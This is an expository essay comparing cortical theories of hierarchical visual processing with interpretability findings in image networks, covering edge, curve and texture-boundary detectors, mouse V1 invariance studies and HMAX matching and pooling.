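# Do cortical theories of hierarchical pattern recognition predict what interpretability finds?

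## Cortical theories, interpretability and what counts as a prediction

The cerebral cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and most of perception, language and planning depends on it. Since the 1960s neuroscientists have described its sensory regions as a hierarchy, in which early stages respond to simple patterns such as edges and later stages combine these into complex ones such as faces. Some theorists add that later stages predict the activity of earlier ones, and that only the errors in those predictions travel onward. Interpretability is a much younger field that studies what the parts inside trained artificial neural networks do. Its researchers have also reported edge detectors, parts that combine into objects, and an order from simple to abstract. The cortical theories may have correctly predicted how many kinds of learning system develop. It is also possible that people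 read the theories into the networks afterwards, or that engineers built in the similarity from the start.

### The cortex and four theories of it

A patch of cortex contains six stacked sheets of cells. Anatomists often call them layers, but "laminae" is less confusing because a layer is also a processing step in an artificial network. The cortex is also divided across its surface into areas, regions with their own connections and response properties. In primates, signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1) through a relay called the lateral geniculate body, then continue through areas such as V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. Most of these forward connections are matched by feedback connections running the other way. *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks* (Hilgetag and Goulas, 2020) explains the convention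 anatomists use to tell the two apart by lamina. Forward connections start mostly in the upper laminae and end in lamina 4, while feedback connections start mostly in the deep laminae and end outside lamina 4, especially in the upper laminae.

The oldest of the theories came from recordings of single neurons in anaesthetised cats. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the retina or visual field where light can change its firing. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) classed 233 of 303 neurons as "simple". Their receptive fields had excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, so they responded to a bar or edge of light only at the right angle and in the right place. The other 70, classed as "complex", also responded to a narrow range of angles, but the exact position of the bar mattered much less.

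Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme that runs only forward to explain both types. Several geniculate cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row connect to one simple cell, which then responds to a line along that row. Several simple cells with the same preferred angle but staggered positions connect to one complex cell, which then responds to a line at that angle in any of those positions. They also imagined a higher-order cell, fed by complex cells, that would respond to a whole form across many positions. They inferred all this from the cells' responses, because nobody could trace a cortical cell's inputs one by one, and they called the diagrams "obviously tentative".

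Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded Palm, put prediction at the centre of his theory of the cortex in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. In his memory-prediction framework, each level of cortex stores sequences of patterns that it has often received. When the input matches part of a stored sequence, the level recalls the rest, passes a constant "name" for the sequence upward and sends expectations of what comes next downward. When the input departs from the sequence, the level passes a more detailed signal upward instead. The next level names sequences of these names, and its names change slowly. They are also invariant, meaning that they stay the same while the input varies in some respect, such as position or size. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) turned the idea into a mathematical model. Each node pairs a detector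 of patterns that occur together with a set of Markov chains, which record how likely each pattern is to follow another.

In *Palmistry*, a review of Hawkins's book, the theoretical neuroscientist Dayan (2004) was sympathetic to the book's ambition but unimpressed by much of its execution. He saw recalling a whole stored pattern from a fragment as a weakened version of the probabilistic inference theorists already used, and he complained that Hawkins ignored everything below the cortex.

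Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, offered a similar picture in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He estimated that the cortex contains about 300 million general-purpose pattern recognisers. In reading, recognisers for pen strokes feed recognisers for letters, which feed recognisers for words. Signals also run downward, so if a smudge hides one letter of a familiar word, the word level primes the letter level to expect the missing letter. Kurzweil extended this scheme from perception to nearly all thought. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that only the theory's name was new, and that programmers had already tried many such systems, often with poor results. Kurzweil had a low opinion of neural networks and expected engineers to build his hierarchy from hidden Markov models, a statistical tool for sequences that he had used in speech recognition.

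Predictive coding is the most specific of the four about what feedback does. Feedback connections carry predictions of lower-level activity, and forward connections carry the errors, which are whatever the predictions missed. When activity in a high area settles on a familiar face, feedback cancels the lower-level activity that the face accounts for, but a new scar on its cheek still produces a signal that travels up. Jiang and Rao (2024), in *Dynamic predictive coding*, extended the scheme to movement. In their model, the higher level sets how the lower level expects its input to change, and prediction errors correct the higher level. The lower level therefore comes to encode single steps and the higher level whole sequences. Predictive coding belongs to a wider family, predictive processing, whose adherents hold that the brain constantly predicts its input but need not accept this wiring.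 *TEVSER*, a 2026 paper on self-representation, traces the history back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who regarded perception as unconscious inference about the causes of sensation.

### How researchers look inside a network

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of this research closest to neuroscience, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines it by its search for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, not just correlations between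 inputs and outputs.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists three working assumptions of this branch: that features are the basic thing to analyse, that weights connect features into circuits, and that the same features and circuits appear in different models. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents with one unit or with a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many units. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Two edge features and the weights that combine them into a corner feature would form a very small circuit. Directions can overlap, so a network can store more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. They often separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained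 to reconstruct the activity from a few active features in a large learned dictionary.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word or fragment of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads the current vectors and adds something to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it has no obvious counterpart in cortex. Because each layer only adds to it, information from an early layer can remain available to the last one.

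A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To find out how the model does this, an interpretability researcher can start by collecting the passages that most strongly activate a particular unit. If they all contain plural subjects, the researcher gives the unit a provisional label, such as "plural subject".

In probing, the researcher trains a simple classifier to tell singular from plural subjects using only the activity in one layer. If the classifier works on new sentences, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. Ablation tests whether it does. The researcher removes or overwrites a component's activity and checks whether the model now writes "is". In steering, the researcher instead adds the "plural" direction to the model's activity while it processes "The key to the cabinet",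 and checks whether it wrongly writes "are".

Interventions are stronger evidence than labels, but they can mislead. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. It also cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a circuit grows exponentially with the number of units.

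### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

All four cortical theories are theories of hierarchy, but the word covers at least four different orderings. The first arranges parts within wholes, as a wheel is part of a car, or as strokes make up letters and letters make up words in Kurzweil's theory. The second runs from narrow kinds to broad ones, as a car is a kind of vehicle. The third orders stages of processing, such as V1 before V2. The fourth orders spans of time. *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* gives the example of a person walking, where "someone walking" stays true for a while as the individual limb movements come and go.

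These orderings need not match. A blurred glimpse is often enough to tell that something is an animal, so a system could detect the broad category at an earlier stage than the ears and legs. A photograph shows a whole building at once, even though a building has more parts than a tune, which takes time to hear.

Even so, theorists tend to conflate order in time with part-whole structure. In *How the Cortex Works*, lecture notes on the central chapter of Hawkins's book, the cortex learns "sequences of sequences" and attaches names to them, such as eye or face. But the notes define a sequence as patterns that accompany each other, "not necessarily in a fixed order". An eye is part of a face and does not come before it in time. Hawkins has a partial defence, because the gaze jumps around a scene and the parts of a face do arrive one after another. That defence applies to animals with moving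 eyes, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a network that receives each photograph whole.

Dayan also distinguishes the way the shapes of an object's parts depend on one another from the way the same object's appearance changes with pose and lighting. A system could be good at assembling parts but bad at coping with a change of lighting.

Even the stages of processing are less definite than they appear in the usual diagrams. The standard chart of the monkey visual system, published by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen in 1991, ranks areas by the cortical layers in which their connections begin and end. Hilgetag and Goulas find it impressive that the ranking rule has only six violations across more than 300 connections, but hundreds of thousands of other rankings satisfy the rule equally well. Counting connection steps from the retina gives a much flatter hierarchy, which fits the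 times at which areas begin to respond far better than the 1991 chart.

Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, add the case of V4. It sits in the middle of the visual hierarchy if one ranks areas by what they represent, but near the very top of the whole cortex if one ranks them by how central they are in the network of connections. So anyone who claims that an artificial network's layers follow "the cortical hierarchy" has to specify which one. The artificial network has ordered stages because an engineer put its layers in order, but it is an empirical question whether parts, kinds or spans of time follow that order.

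### Prediction, accommodation and four tests

Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation. Theorists accommodate a fact when they already know it and shape the theory to fit, whereas a predicted fact follows from the theory without such shaping. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table accommodated the sixty-odd elements that chemists knew and predicted gallium, which was discovered in 1875 and filled one of the gaps he had left. Most people find the prediction of gallium more impressive. The usual explanation is that a theorist who knows a fact can adjust the theory until it fits, so the fit reflects the theorist's ingenuity as much as the theory's truth. Making the prediction before the fact is known rules this out, but a long-known fact also counts as a test if nobody used it to build the theory.

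Hubel and Wiesel designed their scheme to produce simple and complex cells, so the existence of these cells in cats is not evidence for it. Similar detectors in an artificial network might be evidence, because Hubel and Wiesel had no such network to fit their scheme to. Whether the detectors count as evidence depends on four tests.

A prediction has to come before the finding it predicts. Most of the cortical theories are older than the networks in question, but they are about brains. Hawkins ended his book with eleven testable predictions, all about the cortex, including that every area of it contains cells that fire in anticipation of an event. To apply such predictions to a network, someone has to decide, for instance, whether a network layer corresponds to a lamina or to an area. If that person has already seen inside the network, they can choose whichever correspondence makes the prediction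 fit. Requiring the prediction to come first was meant to prevent this.

The prediction must also have been able to fail. Dayan describes a standing dilemma for hierarchical theories. A higher area should sometimes boost the lower-level activity that fits its interpretation, but under predictive coding it should suppress that activity, because the higher area already accounts for it. Hawkins addressed this by proposing two types of neuron within one lamina. Dayan thought the solution neat, and it may be right, but unless the theory specifies which type should dominate and when, it is equally consistent with networks in which feedback raises activity and networks in which feedback lowers it. The claim that later layers are more abstract has the same weakness until someone specifies how to measure abstraction.

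The match must also not have been built into the network, which is a problem for convolutional networks, the dominant image-recognition networks of the 2010s. They descend from the Neocognitron, a layered network for recognising handwritten characters that Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1979 and modelled on simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. Its "S-cells" extracted local features, its "C-cells" tolerated small shifts in those features, and higher layers gradually combined the results. Convolutional networks apply the same small detectors at every position in the image, and many merge the responses of neighbouring positions. When researchers find small receptive fields in early layers, larger ones in later layers and some tolerance of shifts, they are finding what the designers built in. But the networks learn which features to detect. Fukushima had designed the detectors by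 hand in a 1969 forerunner, whereas the Neocognitron and its descendants learned their own, so an edge detector in a trained convolutional network can still count as some evidence.

The way researchers search a network can build in a result, just as the network's architecture can. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. The concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that representations form a hierarchy, with abstract ones built on less abstract ones. On his view, collecting the inputs that most activate a unit is basically what Hubel and Wiesel did with light, and ablation follows experimenters who burned or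 cooled parts of the brain. Sparse autoencoders apply a technique that neuroscientists were using in the 1990s. The idea of a good result carried over too. Neuroscientists found a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later found a unit in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump. Researchers who use these tools on a network are likely to find selective units arranged in a hierarchy, whether or not those are the most important things in it.

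The strength of Sharkey's argument is debatable. He calls it handwavy and grants that the field could just as reasonably be classed as machine learning. Part of the likeness is shallow, since scientists of every sort remove a component to see what changes. One episode in his history also counts against the argument. Early interpretability researchers treated single units as the natural place to look for features, but kept finding units that respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had been reporting the same in neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998, but the interpretability researchers had not taken up the idea. It is hard to attribute the finding to the way they searched, because it hindered their search.

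Lastly, the cortical theory has to predict something that a rival account with no reference to the brain would not. An obvious rival starts from the structure of the input, which Dayan uses to explain why cortex might be hierarchical. Neighbouring pixels in a film tend to resemble each other, objects have parts, and the same face returns in different light. A system that learned the statistics of such films would pick up some of this structure whether or not it otherwise resembled a brain. Jiang and Rao trained their predictive-coding model on natural videos, and its lower level developed receptive fields similar to those of simple cells in V1. This is a success for the model, but if a network with no feedback and no error signals learns similar receptive fields from similar images, the fields are poor evidence for predictive coding in particular.

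A match that fails one of these tests may still be real, and useful to engineers, as Fukushima's borrowing was. But it gives little reason to think that cortical theories predicted what a trained network would contain.

### What the theories lead one to expect

Translated from cortex to artificial networks, the theories suggest seven expectations. They do not all commit to every one.

1. Local detectors: units in early layers respond to small, simple patterns such as an edge at a particular angle. This comes straight from the simple cells of Hubel and Wiesel.
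2. Part-whole composition: later units respond to larger patterns because the weights combine earlier units that respond to the parts. Kurzweil's strokes and letters are the most literal version.
3. One pattern per neuron: each unit stands for one recognisable thing. Kurzweil's recognisers and Hawkins's "name cells" point this way. At the extreme lies the "grandmother cell", which would respond to a single person, and which Haueis and Margulies count among the concepts that neuroscientists dropped for want of evidence.
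4. Layers matching areas: activity in early layers resembles activity in V1, and activity in later layers resembles V4 and then IT, in that order.
5. Rising abstraction: with depth, features become broader in kind, more invariant or longer in time. These are separate claims, and a network could satisfy one without the others.
6. Error signals: some units carry the difference between predicted and actual activity, and go quiet when the input is as expected. Predictive coding requires this, and Hawkins proposed "exception cells" that would behave in much the same way. The forward-only scheme of Hubel and Wiesel has no place for it.
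7. One repeated circuit: the same small computation recurs throughout the network, whatever the input. Hawkins and Kurzweil both believe that the cortex runs a single algorithm everywhere, and *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, a 2016 paper that builds on Hawkins's book, identifies its core as learning and recalling sequences.

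## Feature detectors for edges, curves and texture boundaries

The expectation of local detectors is the easiest of the seven to check, because neuroscientists have measured in detail what early cortical neurons respond to, and researchers can make the same measurements on artificial units.

### Oriented edges

Units in image networks have receptive fields, as neurons do. To find out what a unit or neuron responds to within its field, an experimenter can vary one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and plot the response. Neuroscientists call this plot a tuning curve. For a simple cell in V1, the curve is roughly bell-shaped, with a half-width of about 20 degrees according to *Curvature Blindness from Polarity Breaks and Orientation Channel Fragmentation in V1* (2026). A cell that responds best to a vertical edge therefore responds about half as strongly to an edge tilted 20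 degrees from vertical.

The usual mathematical model of a simple cell's receptive field is a Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out from the centre:

cos(2πfx + φ) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

The x axis runs across the stripes and the y axis along them. The value of f sets how fine the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways and σ sets how slowly they fade. Light excites the cell where the function is positive and inhibits it where the function is negative. If φ places a positive stripe on one side of the centre and a negative stripe on the other, the cell detects an edge.

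Networks that classify photographs learn striped filters in their first convolutional layer so often that *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) treats this as common ground among researchers who agree on little else. Convolution keeps these filters small, but training could have produced blobs instead of stripes.

Vision transformers are a harder test because they cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed stripes at 36 angles to transformers trained in five different ways. They measured how far stripes at similar angles produced similar activity at nine depths in each model. In most of the models, this orientation code peaked in the early or middle layers and then declined. The researchers compare this pattern to the weak orientation selectivity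 of the retina, the peak in V1 and the decline in higher areas. The selective units had half-widths of 15 to 40 degrees, which includes the V1 figure, but the range is so wide that the match is loose.

The depth at which the code peaked depended mainly on the training method. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece, the code had collapsed by a tenth of the way through the network. In the DINO models, which learn without labels, it lasted to about 60 per cent of the depth. In a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer. So orientation tuning appears without convolution, but it is not always limited to the early stages.

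Mohan and colleagues also averaged each response over all image patches. Their results therefore show that transformers encode orientation, but not whether single units do so within a small region of the image, as the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied did within a small region of the visual field.

### Curves, and the ones that seemed to be missing

The best-studied detectors of features other than edges are in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata and colleagues examined ten units in a layer called 3b. They generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, and got curves every time, even when they also optimized the images for variety. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing one unit's responses to them. The photographs that strongly activated that unit reliably contained a curve in the orientation it detects.

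Clear curves are rare in photographs, and their radii are not labelled, so the researchers drew their own. They took this method from experiments on curve-detecting neurons. The best drawings raised a unit's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Each unit had a bell-shaped tuning curve around one orientation, and responded despite changes of colour and across a wide range of radii. Straight edges produced a partial response, as expected if an edge is a curve of infinite radius. Sharp angles did too, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes could shift the response by several standard deviations.

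InceptionV1 was trained only to name the object in a photograph, not to find curves. A companion article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), gives another kind of evidence that these units are curve detectors. It works out the algorithm from the network's weights and reports that artificial curve units built by hand responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The ten tuning curves left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the full circle they should together have covered. The network also contained "double curve" units, each responding to curves at two very different orientations, which suggested that it represented the missing orientations through mixtures of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for these orientations and found curve features that filled several of the gaps. One double-curve unit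 split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps most features inactive, the double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. Gorton calls this a very early report, and it rests on chosen examples.

Each small region of V1 contains cells tuned to every orientation, which is one reason to expect a network's curve detectors to cover every orientation too. But we could expect this without neuroscience, because curves in photographs face every way and a network that detected only some of them would lose useful information.

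Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes second-layer features that each respond to a curve at a particular angle and together cover the full circle. Human annotators labelled about 6,600 features from three transformers for the study, and found edge and coarse texture features like those in convolutional networks. They also found features with no obvious counterpart in cortex. One responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner falls within a single image patch. This happens because the transformer divides the image into a grid of small square patches, which gives it some built-in locality.

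### A detector that researchers found first in a network

Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1, but researchers found high-low frequency detectors in the network first. Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance, so it is high in feathers or wire mesh and low in a smooth or blurred surface. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer that respond when one side of their receptive field contains a fine pattern and the other a coarse one. The researchers wrote that they would not have expected such a feature.

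The photographs that activated one of these units most strongly often showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head of a hummingbird. The unit also responded within a single object, where the brushed metal of a music player met its shiny screen. The researchers also tested the units with artificial patterns, varying the angle of the dividing line and the difference in frequency across it. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle.

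In the layer before the high-low detectors, one group of units responds to fine texture and another to coarse texture, mostly regardless of angle. The weights showed that the fine group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse group does the reverse. In the layer after, eight of the twenty units that draw most heavily on the high-low detectors help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side is fine. The researchers found similar detectors in three other convolutional networks, each about 30 per cent of the way through, which led them to suggest, in passing, that frequency detection "might well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems".

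### A similar pattern in the mouse

Five years later Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something close to it in mouse V1. They were studying invariance in general, meaning how far an image can change before a given neuron stops responding to it. Earlier experimenters had mostly used stripes, objects or faces, so they could find only the invariances they had thought of. Ding and colleagues instead used a model to suggest images.

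On the first day, the researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, corrected for noise in the recordings. They then used these "digital twins" to synthesise, for each neuron, the most exciting image and a set of 20 others. The 20 had to differ from one another as much as possible while each producing at least 85 per cent of the predicted maximum response. On the second day, they showed the synthetic images to the same neurons in the same mice.

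The predictions held up fairly well. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting image, against a predicted 85 per cent. Natural photographs that were even closer to the most exciting image, pixel for pixel, produced only 63 per cent of the response to the varied images. So the model had captured specific ways an image can change without losing the neuron's response.

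For many neurons, the 20 images shared a two-part structure. One part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern in a fixed place, while the other responded to a texture, almost regardless of which piece of it appeared there. Images built with this structure produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, but images that filled the whole field with shifting texture produced only 31 per cent. In about three-quarters of the neurons, the texture part responded best to a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part did.

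Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with stripes of different widths and angles. In the digital twins, 99 per cent of neurons preferred crops that contained a boundary. For 39 per cent, the preferred boundary was a change in stripe width alone, and for another 38 per cent it was a change in both width and angle. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single set of stripes. The team ran this experiment only in the digital twins, not in the animals, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the two-part structure itself.

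The paper says in its discussion that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision, but it does not present the network finding as a prediction that the team set out to test. The parallel is also incomplete, because on the coarse side InceptionV1's detectors respond to low-frequency texture in general, while the mouse neurons require a specific pattern in a specific place.

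The neurons responded to the images in the second day's recordings, so it is unlikely that the features were only a product of using a convolutional model. The team also got similar images from a different model architecture.

Textbooks still present simple and complex cells as the two main types (Bernstein Network, *How mice see*, 2026), but only a small subset of the mouse neurons in the study behaved like complex cells, and the population formed a continuum between the two types. Hubel and Wiesel could not have found a preference for boundaries between textures, because they used spots, bars and edges of light. If the mouse results hold in other species, "simple local detectors" is an incomplete description even of V1. However, monkey V1 is organised differently in important respects, and Ding and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

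They also tested Hubel and Wiesel's inference that cells with little invariance feed cells with more. They used the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from one mouse with an electron-microscope map of the connections between its neurons. The team compared 706 connected pairs with over 18,000 pairs whose fibres ran close together without forming a synapse. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron was more invariant than the sending one by 0.16 on the team's index, compared with 0.14 in the unconnected pairs. Less invariant sending neurons also formed more synapses for each millimetre that the fibres ran close together.

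Both results are consistent with Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, but the first difference is small and barely significant, and all the pairs start from just 19 sending neurons. The connections are also between neurons in the same area and the same laminae, so the results are some evidence that invariance builds up from neuron to neuron, but not that it builds up from one cortical area to the next.

### What 162 vision models have in common

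All these matches concern one kind of detector in a few networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for what recurs across 162 models. They gave every model the same 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded the activity in its penultimate layer. For each model, they made a table S of how similar its activity was for every pair of photographs, and approximated S as WWᵀ. The matrix W gives each photograph a score of zero or more on each of 50 dimensions. Each dimension groups photographs, for example those of food or of round metallic things, and need not correspond to any one unit in the model.

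The researchers measured how widely each dimension recurs by matching it with its counterpart in every other model and averaging the agreement, corrected for chance. Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

Human raters looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They judged that 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, those that recurred most, reflected a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. They could see no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions. Purely visual dimensions, such as colour or texture, were about equally common in both groups.

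Edge detectors are not expected in a penultimate layer, but dimensions closer to the input are less conceptual. A tenth of the way through the networks, raters called only 3 per cent of dimensions purely conceptual and 14 per cent a mixture of concept and appearance. Average agreement between models was also higher there, at 0.38 compared with 0.20 in the penultimate layer. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of dimensions, but it gives no reason to think that early layers vary more between models than late ones.

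Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted the activity of neurons in the IT cortex of two macaques. The correlation across models was 0.53 at the early depth, 0.91 at a late depth and 0.74 at the penultimate layer. Within each model, the more universal half of the penultimate dimensions predicted IT better than the other half. Most of these models were trained without brain data, so the agreement is informative, but it does not show that brains and networks arrive at the same dimensions by the same steps.

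### Image statistics as a rival explanation

Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons encode natural input economically. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm trained to represent patches of natural photographs with few active elements learns oriented, Gabor-like elements, which respond to edges. This rival account therefore also predicts edge detectors.

Edge detectors do well on the other tests. Hubel and Wiesel described them half a century before engineers saw them in the first layers of large image classifiers. Networks could have learned something else, and orientation tuning appeared even in transformers, where convolution could not have encouraged it. The search for these detectors is more open to bias, because experimenters who show a network only stripes will learn only how it responds to stripes. Hubel and Wiesel likewise learned mostly about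 bars and edges. High-low frequency detectors avoid this problem because researchers found them while cataloguing a layer, without looking for such a feature.

Edge and curve detectors don't favor the cortical theories over the rival explanation. Photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, and detecting them helps a learner tell objects apart. InceptionV1 and the vision transformers also lack feedback connections and dedicated error units, so their edge and curve detectors don't specifically support Hawkins's theory or predictive coding. At most, they fit Hubel and Wiesel's feedforward scheme, which makes the same prediction as the rival explanation.

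Mahner and colleagues ran controls that rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that the images alone produce the agreement. Dimensions computed directly from the pixels agreed with those of trained models no better than random noise did, at 0.03. Dimensions from untrained networks agreed with those of trained networks only slightly better. But untrained networks agreed with one another about as well as trained networks did, at 0.22, and the dimensions they shared had no relation to how well they predicted IT. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence of anything brain-like unless training produced it.

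The rival explanation accounts less well for where the detectors appear in a network. The masked autoencoder and the other transformers all learned from photographs, but the orientation code kept growing to the last layer in the masked autoencoder and faded in the others. The training task therefore matters as well as the images. A cortical theory that only places edge detectors in early layers does not explain this difference either.

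High-low frequency detectors are the weakest evidence for the cortical theories, since none of the theories predicted them. The 2021 suggestion about natural vision came before the mouse result, but it did not specify a species, a cortical area or a result that would refute it. Image statistics could explain both findings. InceptionV1 might have learned to use frequency from the blur that camera lenses produce. Mice do not learn to see from photographs, but objects in their surroundings also differ in texture from what lies behind them.

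This explanation can be tested by training a network on images that contain no changes in spatial frequency. If the detectors still appeared, image statistics could not be the reason. The researchers who found the detectors acknowledged that they might not arise in a network trained on suitably artificial images.

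## Building wholes from parts and tolerating change

Edge detectors are weak evidence for the cortical theories because they are useful to almost any system that learns from photographs. The feedforward theories make a more specific claim about the stages after edge detection. A recognition system has to tell a dog from a wolf, but also recognise the same dog when it moves, comes closer or turns its head. These demands conflict, since a detector that ignores changes in appearance may also ignore the differences between dogs and wolves. According to the feedforward theories, cortex meets both demands by alternating two operations. One combines different parts into a more complex pattern, and the other pools detectors that respond to different versions of the same pattern.

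### Matching and pooling in HMAX

The alternation begins with Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, which combine inputs, and complex cells, which pool the simple cells' responses. HMAX, a computer model from 1999, repeats these two steps up to IT cortex. In *A theory of object recognition*, Serre, Kouh and colleagues (2005) expanded HMAX into a theory of roughly the first 150 milliseconds of vision. They assume that signals between areas run mainly forward during that time.

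In its simplest form, a matching unit in HMAX computes

y = exp(−‖x − w‖² / 2σ²)

where x is the list of inputs, w is the unit's preferred pattern of inputs, and ‖x − w‖ is the distance between the two. A perfect match gives 1, and σ sets how slowly the response falls as the match gets worse. A pooling unit then takes the largest response among matching units that share a preferred pattern but differ in position or size:

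y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three matching units respond to the same kind of corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one, at three neighbouring positions. Each unit has two inputs, the strengths of the vertical and horizontal edges at its position. Let w = (1, 1) and σ = 0.5.

| Position | Input x | Squared distance from w | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Middle | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
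| Right | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.14 |

The pooling unit's output is 0.90. If the corner moves one place to the right and leaves blank space behind it, the three responses become 0.02, 0.02 and 0.90, and the output is still 0.90. The output indicates that there is a corner somewhere in the region, but not where it is.

A sum would also tolerate the shift fairly well, going from 1.06 to 0.94, but weak matches add up in a sum. An input of (1, 0.3) at all three positions is mostly vertical edge, and each unit responds to it at only 0.38. The sum is 1.13, which is more than the real corner produced, whereas the maximum is 0.38.

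Neurons may not compute an exact maximum, so Serre and colleagues also give a softer version. Without its small constant and final squashing function, the formula is Σxᵢ^(q+1) / Σxᵢ^q, an average that gives stronger inputs more weight. For the responses in the table, it gives 0.79 when q is 1 and 0.89 when q is 2, and it approaches the maximum as q grows.

The matching units in this version learn from photographs. Serre and colleagues showed the model 1,000 of them, and each unit in the middle layers stored as its w the activity that a patch of a photograph produced in the layer below. Pooling units could in principle learn which detectors to group from which ones respond in succession, as when an edge moves across the visual field. Serre and colleagues did not simulate this and chose the groupings themselves.

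The theory treats changes of viewpoint differently from changes of position and size. After experimenters trained monkeys to recognise unfamiliar objects shaped like bent paperclips, many IT neurons responded to an object at new sizes and positions without further training, but most tolerated only limited rotation in depth, with a half-width of about 20 degrees. About a tenth of the tuned neurons responded to their object from any viewpoint. In the theory, pooling over position and size therefore works for any object, but the system must see several views of an object before it can recognise that object from any angle. This suggests that in a trained network, detectors that tolerate changes of viewpoint should draw on earlier detectors that each respond most strongly to one view.

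### Edges, cars and dog heads in InceptionV1

The second layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, has units much like complex cells. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) calls them "complex Gabor" units. They respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is dark, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. Each sums the outputs of several first-layer edge detectors with similar angles. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell pools simple cells at different positions, but a unit in this layer receives input from only one position, so its tolerance comes from pooling different filters there.

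The first-layer filters mostly come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If an edge gives one filter a total of 3, it gives the other −3, and the network replaces negative totals with zero. Apart from the effect of small offsets, at most one filter in a pair is therefore active. Since the other filter's output is zero, adding the two outputs gives the same result as taking the larger one, as HMAX does.

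Composition starts one layer later, where small curve and corner detectors draw on short edge segments. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed the process up to whole objects, such as cars, which a unit in a middle layer detects. Its weights are positive for window detectors at the top of its receptive field and for wheel detectors at the bottom. The weights therefore specify where each part belongs, as Kurzweil's account of strokes and letters would require.

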